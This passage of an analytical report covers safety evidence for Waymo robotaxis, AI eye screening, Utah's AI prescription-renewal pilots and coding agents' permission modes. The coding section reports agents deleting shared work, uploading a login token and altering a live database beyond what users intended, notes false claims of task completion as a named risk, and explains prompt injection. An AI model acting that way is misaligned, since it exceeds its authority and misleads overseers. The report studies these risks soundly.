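The crash comparisons come from Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The earlier one took human crash rates from police databases and corrected them for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The later one divided crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, and that injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly.

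The certainty of the estimates depends on the kind of crash. Serious injuries are rare, so the confidence interval for their reduction is wide, from 39% to 99%, though all of it favours Waymo.

Waymo supplies the mileage for these rates, and its employees wrote the crash studies. However, companies must report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the number of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Its results agree in direction with these rates on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, although the method cannot show how often either kind happens. The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars and found reductions of 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so newer cars alone do not explain the advantage.

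This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets, where the cars did the vast majority of their driving.

### How many of the miles were on freeways?

Waymo's headline totals combine freeway and street miles, but the dates limit how large the freeway share can be. Public freeway rides began on 12 November 2025, seven weeks before the end of the period covered by the 170.7-million-mile total. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, and its later totals imply roughly 3 to 4 million a week early in 2026. At those rates, it drove between 14 and 28 million miles on all roads in the seven weeks, so freeways account for at most about a sixth of the total.

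The freeway portion must have been much smaller. Only the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix had public freeway rides at first, many trips there did not use a freeway, and freeway trips still began and ended on ordinary streets. Employees' earlier freeway rides probably add little. The 56.7-million-mile comparison ended in January 2025, before any public freeway rides.

Even on the generous assumption that Waymo had driven 20 million freeway miles without a death, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its freeway death rate at 15 per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the average for all American roads. Combining these miles with Waymo's city miles would hide how weak the evidence on freeway safety is.

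### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review the incidents, and it restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. These details come from Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

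The improvements did not prevent a similar failure in the Bay Area. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. SFist (2026) reported that a Bay Area passenger had posted that week that his car accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks and that police chased it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

According to the filing, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A sudden stop is riskier on a freeway than on a street, so there is good reason for a car to keep moving. But doing so is dangerous if the open space ahead is reserved for a construction crew, and this trade-off comes up less often in city driving.

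Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The company filed the recall on 17 June for 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the fleet on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. The filing lists no collisions or injuries.

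Waymo had a commercial reason to return to freeways quickly. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* pointed out that longer journeys could deter commuters when the company planned to be in more than 20 cities by the end of the year.

Nine days of driving could not have shown that the fix worked. The filing lists three dates with incidents in the roughly 27 weeks after public freeway rides began, or one every nine weeks. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed 3 × 9 = 27 weeks of similar driving without an incident to be 95% confident that the new rate was below the old one. Waymo could replay the known incidents in simulation much faster, and presumably did. Success in those replays would show that the software can handle closures like the ones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, but not necessarily closures that look different.

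### California bars Waymo from freeways

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. These counts come from Waymo's November recall documents, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The three entries on 9 November were apparently the ones the DMV reported, in which cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

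A day after the Burlingame incident, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A map of planned roadworks cannot show this kind of traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop everyone behind them.

The DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November. It called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The department noted that these entries had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said the same day that it had paused freeway driving in its other markets too. The pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles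 County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the incident. In the autumn, it had not ended freeway service by 9 November despite the eight earlier entries, and the state imposed the ban instead. Waymo's committees may have judged each event minor because nobody was hurt. But a pattern that returns after a recall is also evidence about whether the recall worked, even if each event alone seems tolerable.

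Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which the company reported no collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision and covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for hand-directed traffic on 6 November. On 30 November it still had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways as a temporary one.

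The vehicle totals in Waymo's recalls differ mainly because the fleet was growing and each recall covered the cars that could have the fault.

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless cars that had run the faulty software |
| 6 May 2026 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations, up to 20 April |
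| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive themselves on freeways, up to 19 May |
| 19 November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |
| 19 November 2026 | Responding to hand-directed traffic | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |

Many of the same cars appear in every row, so adding the totals would count them several times.

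### Flooded roads

A company can use a scope limit as a repair, as Waymo did in its recall for flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. That day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and its weather restrictions so that the cars could not drive at times and in places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

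Waymo described this as a change to the "approved scope of operation" and an interim remedy while it developed a permanent one. All 3,791 cars received it on the day of the incident, before the Safety Board had decided to hold a recall. Tesla could not have fixed its customers' cars as easily, because the owners choose where to drive.

The narrower scope reduced how often the software would have to stop for deep water, but did not give it the ability to do so. This approach works only if Waymo can predict where floods will occur. A freeway ban is more dependable in this respect because freeways are fixed on the map. A rule to avoid only construction zones depends on complete and current information about closures, and the Phoenix incidents show that Waymo's cars can miss a planned closure.

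### School buses and a disputed fix

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

A software update caused the problem, not a new environment. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as an obstruction and make it move (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The older feature had not caused the problem by itself, so the record of earlier versions did not show how this one would behave.

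Waymo distributed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The company said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils were arriving and leaving, which would have narrowed the service temporarily, much like the flood restrictions. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The NTSB began investigating incidents with Austin school buses in January 2026.

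On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update.

That proves that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period after the fix lasted up to 50 weeks. If the weekly rate had not changed, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the fix (50 ÷ 59). A smaller majority would mean that the rate had fallen, especially as the fleet was growing. To determine whether the fix helped, NHTSA needs the number of stopped buses that the cars met in each period.

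Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. The Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is relevant to overall risk, but it cannot show whether the software does what Waymo promised in the recall.

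### What a low injury rate shows about closed lanes

Waymo responded to the November recalls by saying that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and greatly reduces crashes that cause injuries. In September it had claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes. If this is right, banning Waymo from freeways could increase injuries overall, because passengers may travel with more dangerous human drivers instead.

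However, an average injury rate can hide a rare hazard. The 7.1-million-mile study used a human benchmark of about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 280 per 100 million. A fleet with an 80% lower rate would have 56. Suppose the fleet also had two crashes over that distance in which it drove into construction crews, killing one worker each time. The total would be 58, still a 79% reduction, but those two deaths alone would exceed the American average of about one death per 100 million miles.

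The closed-lane events also do not appear in the injury record, because none led to a reported collision. Waymo's filings and recall documents list 24 of them, with 6 in April, 7 in May and 11 in the autumn. By the rule of three, 24 entries into closed lanes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight. That bound is too optimistic, because several cars entered the same closure with the same software, so the events were not independent.

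Human drivers also enter closed lanes, so a fair comparison would measure how often they and Waymo's cars do so per closure they encounter. The injury statistics include neither rate. Passengers may benefit from a car that is safer on average, but a worker behind a line of cones depends on the car recognising the cones.

The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo plans to continue highway tests with a trained specialist in the car, which would let it collect the evidence. If its cars handled 300 varied closures correctly without the specialist intervening, the rule of three would put an upper bound of one closure in 100 on the failure rate. That rate might still be too high for a fleet that encounters closures every night.

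## AI that diagnoses and renews prescriptions without a doctor

Two American medical systems started with limits as specific as Waymo's service area. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, after a clinical trial. The second system, from the start-up Doctronic, renews prescriptions in Utah under a waiver of state law announced in January 2026. Utah is collecting much of the safety evidence during the pilot.

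### What IDx-DR may do

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, and it can threaten sight before the person notices symptoms. Most people with diabetes need regular eye tests, but many don't get them. IDx-DR moves the test to a primary care clinic, where staff photograph both eyes. If the software finds more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, it advises another test in 12 months. It gives no result when the photographs are too poor to analyze.

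The 2018 authorisation covered people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It allowed only one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA advised against using the system in pregnancy, when retinopathy can worsen quickly, or for patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The software does not screen for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma.

The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018. It enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography operated the camera after four hours of training. The trial compared the software's results with the judgments of expert graders at a University of Wisconsin reading centre, a stricter standard than an ordinary doctor's opinion. The graders used wider photographs and retinal scans that were not given to the software.

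Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial had recruited extra high-risk patients, and correcting for this gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both exceeded the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%.

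### IDx-DR after the trial

About 24% of the people in the trial's analysis had the disease, and 73% of the software's positive results were correct. In a population where only 8% have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 42% of positive results correct, so most of the patients referred to specialists would not have the disease.

Amber van der Heijden and colleagues tested a European version in a Dutch diabetes programme, also in 2018. Only 898 of 1,415 people had photographs good enough for both the software and the specialists. In the same patients, the software's sensitivity (the share of cases it found) was 91% on one scale for grading retinopathy and 68% on another, so a sensitivity figure means little without the definition of a case.

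The FDA cleared a revised version of IDx-DR for the same task in 2021, but much of the widening after 2018 came from rival products. The 2018 decision had created a new category of device, which later products could enter by showing that they were substantially equivalent to one already in it and providing their own clinical performance data. The FDA cleared EyeArt for use with Canon cameras in 2020 and AEYE-DS, which uses a single photograph of each eye, in 2022. In 2024 it cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera, which a clinic can carry to the patient. These rival products widened the use of automated eye tests in general, but a clinic could not assume that the IDx-DR trial applied to a handheld camera.

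### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A medical AI system may need many updates, and a full application for each would be slow. Congress gave the FDA an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each change the maker intends to make
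- a protocol for the data, retraining, tests and pass marks, and for delivering the update to users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without another application, as long as they pass the tests in the protocol. A plan for an eye-screening system might cover a second camera of similar quality and set a minimum sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test images. If an update fails its test, the maker can't lower the pass mark and release it anyway. The maker generally needs a new application for a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a new intended use, such as detecting glaucoma.

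Such a plan is almost exactly what this reference means by an evidence gate. One weakness is that the maker runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. The law does prevent one kind of gradual drift. A rival that wants to show equivalence must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, rather than one the maker has since changed under its plan.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

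Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms under which it renews prescriptions. Despite the title, all parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the renewal service went live that December.

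The AI may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI may not renew controlled substances, the legal category for drugs with a potential for abuse. It also may not renew injectables, short-course antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

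A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. The case goes to a doctor if the Surescripts records show a newer prescription, the information conflicts or the case is too complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

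Human review was to decrease in three phases. A Utah doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would check every decision afterwards. From then on, they would check 5% to 10% of decisions each month. The agreement lists measures for judging each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious errors is below 1.2%.

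The state has since tightened the requirements for leaving phase one. Doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, and the state must still approve the move to phase two, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because a clean record with allergy tablets is poor evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will have to review 2,250 renewals instead of 250.

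A change control plan would fill a gap in the agreement. Doctronic intends to keep improving the system, including by training it on clinical outcomes, but the agreement doesn't require the count of reviewed renewals to restart after an update. A new version could therefore be credited with an earlier version's record even though no doctor has fully checked the new one.

Doctronic must report every month on renewals accepted and denied, how often it agreed with doctors, and complaints. It must also report any harm it learns of. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue but does not require insurance. The state's current rules require companies to carry malpractice insurance for AI or to insure themselves, and Doctronic says it has such a policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Yet the company's terms of use said it "cannot be held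 liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap.

### What the agreement rates measure

At the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, with Doctronic's founders among its authors. The AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in at least 90 cases, the plans counted as aligned even though the diagnoses differed. That may be reasonable if both conditions call for rest and fluids, but it suggests that the study defined agreement loosely. The study also tested a different task from renewal, since a patient with a new cough needs a diagnosis,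 while someone renewing a heart drug needs a check on whether anything has changed.

The pilot's own results, which the state published in May 2026, are more relevant. They cover the first five months, and Doctronic's doctors did the reviews.

| What the AI did | Share of cases | What reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72% | The first doctor agreed in 91% |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 28% | The doctor agreed in 69% and called the rest overcautious |

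Weighting the two rows gives overall agreement of about 85%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that either the first or a second doctor found 97% of recommended renewals appropriate. But a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. It also could not catch problems the first doctor had missed in the renewals they approved.

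Reviewers also judged the renewals on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the doctor might not know about it either, and the two would agree because both lacked that information. The Surescripts records don't contain laboratory results or a doctor's notes. In its May memorandum, the state conceded that such gaps matter most in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's whole purpose.

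Utah judges the AI against how often doctors agree with each other. The state's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Matching that rate is a sensible minimum, since two careful doctors can differ on a borderline case. But disagreements between doctors may be harmless while the AI's include a few dangerous ones, and a single rate would not show the difference. In a letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians (ACP) likewise objected that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

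The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had classed the disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. However, outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system. The state later began an independent evaluation, which should carry more weight than the company's classification.

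### The medical board asks for a halt

At the launch, a doctor still approved every renewal, although Fortune (2026) reported that an AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". The plan to end these approvals alarmed medical bodies. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the American Medical Association argued that AI should support physicians, not replace them.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it had started. On 20 April, it called for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

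The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that doctors were approving every renewal in phase one and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That answered the immediate safety concern, but not the board's objection to phases two and three.

Two weeks later, the state accepted part of the criticism in a memorandum. The memorandum recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state later did so, and also removed butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, a doctor's visit at around 90 days, and recent laboratory results on file. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. The proposed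 laboratory tests are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's statement that the list excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

The state recommended that Doctronic ask each patient for their full medical record or offer a free video visit, and note the reason if the patient declined both. Requiring the record would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

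The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The original agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the state.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah expanded the wider programme faster than Doctronic's own pilot. A second company, Legion Health, won permission to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, except benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. In October 2026 the state announced further pilots, including a physical therapy programme and prescription renewals by August AI. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators would also take part.

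The largest step was Nolla Health's acne service, which can issue a patient's first prescription. It assesses how severe the acne is from photographs and a questionnaire, then chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels. It does not treat severe acne, pregnant patients or anyone under 18, and it cannot prescribe oral drugs.

| Doctor's review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first prescriptions for acne |
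|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before issue | First 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| A sample, afterwards | 5% to 10% a month | Weekly |

Nolla's stages come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Utah's published rules for pilots of this kind differ in some details and are stricter in others. They require two doctors to approve each early prescription. Before the AI can prescribe alone, doctors must agree with it at least 95% of the time, and it must have caught every case it should have refused. A severe adverse event automatically returns the service to full human review, like the automatic rollbacks in the aviation rules.

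The 95% threshold has no counterpart in Doctronic's agreement, but 100 patients are too few to test it well. If doctors agreed in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but this is also a company figure that measures agreement rather than whether patients' skin improved.

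Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had warned about scope creep after the Doctronic launch, telling Stanford Law School's publication that approving one use of AI often leads quickly to a much larger presence than anyone first envisioned. By the definition used here, the acne pilot isn't scope creep, because the state made a separate decision with its own reviewers, exclusions and gate. But Doctronic's pilot can't have provided much of the evidence for that decision, because its record of renewing blood-pressure tablets has little bearing on whether another company's software can recognise acne.

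Further expansion is likely. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 new proposals. Doctronic has held talks with regulators in Arizona and hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs to its list. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle expects AI to prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections before long, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device, which could require FDA review before use. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's programme, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). As a result, software that renews blood thinners did not go through the kind of federal trial, with published thresholds, that was used for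 software that refers patients to an eye specialist.

### Off-label use and doctors' habits

An authorisation limits what a company may promote, but US law lets doctors use a legally marketed drug or device for a patient or condition outside its label, which is called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of American prescriptions for widely used medicines were off-label, and that most of these had little scientific support.

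A clinic could use IDx-DR off-label by testing a 15-year-old, or a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy. The software would still give a definite result, but the pivotal trial would not show how often it is right for such patients. Software can enforce some of these limits, for example by asking for a date of birth, but it can't easily detect an existing diagnosis that nobody enters. Abràmoff has argued that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors when doctors use it as labelled, which would give clinics a reason to stay within the label.

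The AI in the Utah pilot can also be asked to renew a drug that a doctor originally prescribed off-label. Doctronic's list gives heart failure and high blood pressure as the uses of spironolactone, but dermatologists often prescribe it for acne. The clause that limits the AI to the list mentions only medications, so it is unclear whether the AI may renew spironolactone for acne or must pass the case to a doctor.

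Habit can weaken a limit even when everyone follows the rules. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A doctor who approves Doctronic's renewals all day may start to defer to it in the same way. The doctor and the AI would then agree more often even if the software hadn't improved, and that would strengthen the case for removing the doctor. The state could test for this by having some reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, or by slipping in cases with known errors.

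### Do the gates delay useful care?

Delay does harm if a system helps people who would otherwise go without care, and there is good evidence that AI eye screening helps such people. Risa Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins ran a randomised trial, published in 2024, with 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had the AI eye test during a routine diabetes visit, and the other was referred to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the second.

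That gap was almost inevitable, because the AI test itself counted as the exam. The follow-up rate is more informative. Of the patients the AI flagged, 64% later saw a specialist, about three times the rate in the referral group. The participants were younger than 22, the minimum authorised age. The study was a better way to explore a wider scope than routine off-label use, because it had a control group and the researchers published the results.

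A second Johns Hopkins study compared clinics that adopted the AI with clinics that didn't. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients who had their yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics that adopted it. The study did not assign clinics at random, and Abràmoff was a co-author of both studies.

Payment, equipment and clinic routines seem to have limited these benefits more than the FDA's authorisation requirement did. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for AI retinopathy tests between 2018 and mid-2023, although more than 30 million people in the US have diabetes and IDx-DR was authorised throughout that period.

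Supporters of Utah's pilot cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost, so faster renewals could prevent only part of the harm. After three months, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

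During phase one, patients can still request a renewal online at any hour, and a doctor approves it before it goes to the pharmacy. Extending phase one takes more of Doctronic's physicians' time and may make patients wait. Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, usually for 30 days.

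## Coding agents: from approving every action to automatic approval

A coding agent writes software, installs packages and executes commands. Early agents either asked a person to approve most of these steps or worked in a sealed environment where mistakes could do little damage. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a second model that reviews actions in the user's place, and in August Anthropic made this automatic review the default for many customers. Anthropic's tests show that its reviewing model catches far more dangerous commands than typical users do, but not that it matches a person who reads every request carefully.

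### What a coding agent does

A user might ask an agent to make a website's login page work on phones. The agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session the user wrote about four prompts, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

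Reading the finished code doesn't reveal everything the agent did. A command can delete data or expose secrets without leaving a trace in the code, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. Agents deleted work from a shared code store after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In each case the agent was trying to do the user's task but went further than the user intended.

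Claude Code's default was therefore to ask before every file change and every command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as purposefully conservative. The product enforced this scope limit, and the user could stop an action before it did harm. But users couldn't leave a long task running unattended, because the agent would soon stop and wait for approval.

Operating software, which includes putting it into service, configuring it and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions over those seven months, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A mistake in operating software can affect a live system immediately, so careful approval was becoming more valuable.

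### Codex and the internet

When OpenAI launched its agent Codex on 16 May 2025, it restricted the agent's access instead of requiring approval for each command. Each task ran in an isolated workspace on OpenAI's servers, and the agent had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) told users to review all the code before using it.

The safety document for the launch, OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), lists four risks particular to the product. It names the missing network connection as a safeguard against three of them: harmful requests, mistakes and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an AI agent will read and follow them. Without a connection, an agent that followed such instructions could not send the user's code to the attacker or delete data on another computer.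 (The fourth risk was that Codex would falsely claim to have finished a task.)

On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let users turn on internet access and opened Codex to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. Internet access lets Codex install software that a project depends on, upgrade packages and run tests that need outside resources, according to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026). McKay writes in *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* that developers had been asking for this access.

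OpenAI kept internet access off by default, and users who turned it on could restrict it to chosen sites and types of request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "complex tradeoffs" in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in *Codex agent internet access* (2025). Willison thought the approach was sensible but worried that any of the 71 sites on OpenAI's ready-made list might provide a way to leak data.

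The published safety evidence covered only the version without internet access. In OpenAI's tests, Codex ignored planted instructions 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, an agent could do little harm offline but might leak a company's code if it had internet access. The changelog entry reports no tests of Codex online, and OpenAI's (2025) web summary of the safety document still describes an agent without internet access.

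Internet access nevertheless remains off by default, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Agent internet access*. The company also restricts the agents its own staff use. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that Codex, when used inside the company, can reach expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and is blocked from others.

### How users widened the scope themselves

Users of Claude Code could stop its requests for approval by telling it not to ask again about a type of command, writing a rule that approved certain commands in advance, or turning the permission checks off altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how common this had become by the summer of 2026.

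| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Rejected a request for permission to act | 3% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that Claude proposed | 39% of plans |
| Wrote a standing rule that approves some commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Turned checks off at least once, or chose "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |
| Started with checks off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Some standing rules cover a few harmless commands, but many are broad enough to let almost any command run. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

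*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI had written similarly broad rules, and that others had switched to a mode with no enforced limits.

This is scope creep in the sense used here. Claude Code still asked first by default in June 2026, but individual users had removed much of the limit for convenience, without new evidence about safety and without either company needing to change the product.

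Both companies blame approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The high approval rate doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users read some of what Claude presents. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so that rate and the approval rate don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

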